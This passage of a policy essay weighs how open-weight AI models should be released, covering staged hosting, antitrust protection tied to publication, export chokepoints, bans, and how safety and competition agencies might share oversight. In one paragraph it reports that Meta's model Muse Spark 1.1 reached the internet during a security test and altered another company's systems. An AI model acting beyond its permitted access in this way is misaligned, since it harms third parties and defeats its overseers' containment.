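NTIA listed one restriction milder than a complete ban, letting the public use a model only through a hosted service. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* treats hosting as a step towards publishing the weights. The US developer would first offer a model to a limited group, such as security teams, then to the public with monitoring. It could also let customers train the model on their own data without giving them the weights. It would publish the weights last, if at all. At each step the company would choose "the most open option the evidence supports".

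Thinking Machines used this approach to decide whether to publish two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and trained versions that complied with harmful requests to see what they could do. It found that neither model was likely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, so it published both. This is the added-risk test with existing open-weight models as the baseline, so many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. The company also admits it hasn't settled what evidence should move a model to the next stage.

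*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a similar tiered system, in which a model's openness would depend on demonstrated safety and the risks of its setting. OpenAI told NTIA that offering its main models as a service had let it reduce risks it discovered only after release, often in ways that would have been impossible with published weights.

The value of a hosted stage depends on what defenders do with the time. Suppose open weights would save buyers $30 million a month, and a hosted version would save them $15 million because only the developer sells it. Criminals using the open weights would cause $50 million of damage a month for the first two months, while companies repaired the flaws the model can find, and $5 million a month after that. With the hosted version, the damage would be $2 million a month. Over a year, these invented numbers give the following results.

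| Choice | Savings | Damage | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | $360 million | $150 million | $210 million |
| Host for two months while defenders repair flaws, then publish | $330 million | $54 million | $276 million |
| Host for two months while nobody repairs anything, then publish | $330 million | $144 million | $186 million |
| Host all year | $180 million | $24 million | $156 million |

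The two-month wait is the best choice if defenders use it and worse than immediate publication if they don't. Thinking Machines similarly says that safe release depends on society's readiness as well as on the model.

The company also says that letting customers train a hosted model provides most of the benefits of openness. That may be true of the benefits of adapting a model to a customer's work, but customers still can't move the model to a cheaper host. Thinking Machines sells such a service, called Tinker.

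### Antitrust protection in exchange for open weights

Leading developers want Congress to protect them from antitrust liability when they cooperate on security. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes limiting this safe harbour to developers that publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once those versions have passed independent risk evaluations.

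The think tank argues that application makers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are voluntary one-offs that nobody can plan around. A release schedule would let them plan, and hosts would compete to sell the published models at close to the cost of computing. Predictable releases and low prices would give buyers something in return for any competition they lost when the developers cooperated.

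How much competition publication would restore depends on how long developers wait. If American developers published their models six months after launch, the weights would add little danger and put little pressure on prices, because people could already download something better. If they published after one month, the weights would add much more competition and possibly much more danger.

The scheme could also give some developers a reason to want their models to fail the evaluation. A developer that would rather keep its weights private could do so after a failure and still have the antitrust protection. Congress could prevent this by requiring the developer to publish its best model that passes.

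Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, would instead require large developers to publish small "analog" models, trained similarly to their largest models and distilled from them. Researchers could study these for clues about how the large models behave. But a small copy couldn't do the hardest tasks, so it would help researchers more than buyers who want an alternative to the original.

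### Deciding component by component

Nobel and colleagues propose that policymakers decide how open each component of an AI system should be, then adjust the law on liability, competition, intellectual property, trade and government support to match. Officials worried about weapons could leave the weights closed but require the developer to disclose its system prompts and operating records, so that outsiders could check for failures. If the concern is monopoly, officials would look at what stays closed after a release, because a company can publish a model's weights and still make users dependent on its cloud service or its skill in adapting the model.

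Nobel and colleagues warn that a decision about one component changes the value of others. Open weights do less for competition, for example, if one company controls the computing power needed to run them. They offer no threshold, because they think policymakers must choose between conflicting goals. The openness that helps a start-up challenge OpenAI can also help a foreign military. Their approach gives a regulator more options than "open" or "closed", which makes it easier to find a milder rule, but the regulator still has to decide which goal takes priority.

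### What a ban would involve

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether a government could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on.

A ban could apply to developers that publish weights, platforms that distribute them, cloud companies that run them or businesses that use them. NTIA suggested that the government could order platforms not to carry restricted weights. An order to platforms or cloud companies would be easier to enforce than a ban on use, because officials can inspect a data centre more easily than every office computer. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly concludes that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

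The number of chokepoints depends on the size of the model. Most people who want to run Kimi K3.1 Pro have to rent machines, so a cloud company could refuse them. But *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that some open-weight models are small enough for a personal device. Once people have downloaded such a model, officials have almost no way to stop them from using it.

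A US ban on Chinese models would make American companies less dependent on China, but companies elsewhere could keep using them. Hedlin argues that the US will cede the global market for open models to China unless it develops safer ones. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, also prefers better American models to a ban. It notes that the US government can already prosecute theft of trade secrets, act against people who use false credentials, restrict access to chips, and decline to buy particular models.

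### The tests applied to four cases

The table applies the tests to two releases and two restrictions. The restrictions are an agreement between leading closed developers and a ban on US businesses using foreign open-weight models.

| Case | Bystander test | Rivalry test | Added-risk test | Milder-rule test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap open model well behind the frontier | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial | No new restriction needed |
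| Free model close to the frontier | Possibly harmful | Beneficial | Depends on the baseline | Test and perhaps delay it |
| Agreement to withhold weights | Harms buyers, may help outsiders | Harmful | Helps only until others catch up | Fails |
| Ban on foreign open models | Harmful | Harmful | Removes little risk | Fails |

Amazon's Ergo, the cheap model, counts as good competition under all the tests. It was about six months behind the frontier in early December and competes mainly on price, and people could already download stronger models. Some fraudsters will use it, but they already had alternatives. This conclusion would change if Ergo were unusually good at something dangerous, which is possible because a model can trail in general ability and still lead in biology.

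The tests also give consistent results for the ban. Buyers would pay more, criminals would still have the model weights, and no developer would have to test anything. The government could protect its own networks with narrower limits on what it buys, so a ban confined to military systems might pass the milder-rule test.

#### The free model close to the frontier

The bystander and rivalry tests give different results for a model like Kimi K3. It was much cheaper than the closed models that already had its abilities, which makes it beneficial under the rivalry test. But a low price also lets an attacker try more targets. The rivalry test misses this harm because it treats all price competition as beneficial, so the bystander test is the better guide here.

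The result of the added-risk test depends on which existing model the new one is compared with. A new open-weight model may let an attacker do little more than the previous best open-weight model did, but much more than a closed model with its safeguards on.

Under the milder-rule test, the case for testing before publication is much stronger than the case for a ban. An article in Tech Policy Press, a news and opinion site, argued for such testing using the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1. During a security test, the model reached the internet because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and the article argued that this was no reason to test it less thoroughly. An open release needs more thorough testing, since the developer can't fix every copy afterwards.

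#### The agreement to withhold weights

The bystander test gives a mixed result for the agreement, because buyers lose access to cheaper models while outsiders may be safer. A regulator would have to weigh the buyers' loss against any gain in outsiders' safety, but a US court would probably count only the buyers' loss.

The rivalry test gives a clearer answer. The agreement would end competition that helps buyers without stopping the competition that endangers everyone else. If the developers stopped publishing weights, hosts could no longer compete to sell their models more cheaply, but the developers could still race one another to build more powerful closed models and cut their testing to do it.

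The added-risk test favours the agreement only while no other developer can publish an equally capable model. At the current lag, that period might be about three months.

Developers could get much of the safety benefit from a milder agreement, in which they promise to complete the same tests before publishing and each decides alone how to respond to the results. This would not be enough if a developer published a model that had failed, so a statute might have to give the tests some legal force. Withholding every model above a general capability threshold would still fail the milder-rule test, because many of those models might be harmless.

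### Why the line is hard to draw

A single release can be both beneficial and harmful, often for the same reason. A model that finds flaws in code well helps hospitals secure their networks, but it also helps criminals break into them. A longer delay before publication reduces the danger but also makes the model less useful as competition. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* observes that people increasingly understand the risks of models behind the frontier, while the risks of frontier models may be new and unfamiliar. Openly releasing a frontier model would also put the most pressure on closed developers' prices.

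Buyers see the benefits within weeks, while a disaster may take years to happen. Suppose a release saves buyers $60 million a year but carries a 1 in 200 chance each year of a $20 billion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million a year, so on average the release does more harm than good. But there is a 95% chance that ten years will pass without a disaster. A regulator that judged the release only by its first ten years would probably see $600 million of savings and no harm.

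People can also disagree about a release because they are thinking about different periods. CSET notes that some people who favour publishing today's models may oppose publishing future ones, and that longer-range predictions are more speculative. A competition authority studying this year's prices and a safety body studying next year's models could reach different conclusions and both be right.

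Thresholds become outdated quickly. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI defined potentially dangerous general-purpose models as having, among other things, at least "tens of billions" of weights. The following July, NTIA pointed to Llama 3 8B, a Meta model that was too small to meet this definition, with 8 billion weights, but beat the company's older 70-billion-weight model on several tests. NTIA suggested also considering other features, such as training data, the number of users and performance on particular tasks. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would last longer than one based on size, but officials would still have to replace the tests as models became able to pass them.

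### Dividing the work between agencies

One way to manage these difficulties is to let a safety body decide which abilities are too dangerous to publish and how long developers should wait. A competition authority would then make sure companies compete within those limits and don't use them to keep out rivals.

The best argument for this arrangement is that the two kinds of agency have different evidence and skills. The FTC can demand contracts, prices and internal emails, while CAISI and AISI can test whether a model could help someone grow a virus. Judges would also no longer have to decide whether the benefits of an agreement between competitors outweigh the harm to buyers, a comparison that US antitrust law doesn't allow them to make.

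The pharmaceutical industry already works roughly this way. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether medicines are safe and effective, and the FTC polices competition between the companies that sell them. In *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma*, which ended in 2019, the FTC accused a drug maker of trying to delay cheaper copies of its antibiotic by sending the FDA 43 filings and bringing three lawsuits. The FDA eventually rejected the company's arguments and approved the copies. The FTC said the delay had cost buyers hundreds of millions of dollars, which the FDA had no duty to consider.

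But the FTC sued in 2017, five years after the FDA approved the copies, and lost because the conduct had ended long before. An AI developer could likewise use safety objections to delay a cheaper open-weight model, and a lawsuit five years later would be useless in a market where the best open model changes every few months.

The best argument against dividing the work is that neither agency would have to decide whether a release was worth its risk. Safety officials might also be too strict, because everyone will know if they approve a model that helps cause an epidemic, but few people will blame them for a cheaper service that never appeared. The leading closed developers employ many of the people who understand the most capable models, so officials could come to depend on the companies that gain from strict rules.

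Legislators could reduce these problems by making the agencies consult each other. Before a safety body restricted a type of release, the competition authority would estimate the cost to buyers, name the companies that would be excluded, and suggest any milder rule it thought would work. The safety body would have to answer in writing. Legislators would still need to decide how much extra risk the public should accept for cheaper AI, since neither technical tests nor price data can settle that. They would also need to set a deadline of a few weeks, because someone else could publish an equally capable model during a longer review.
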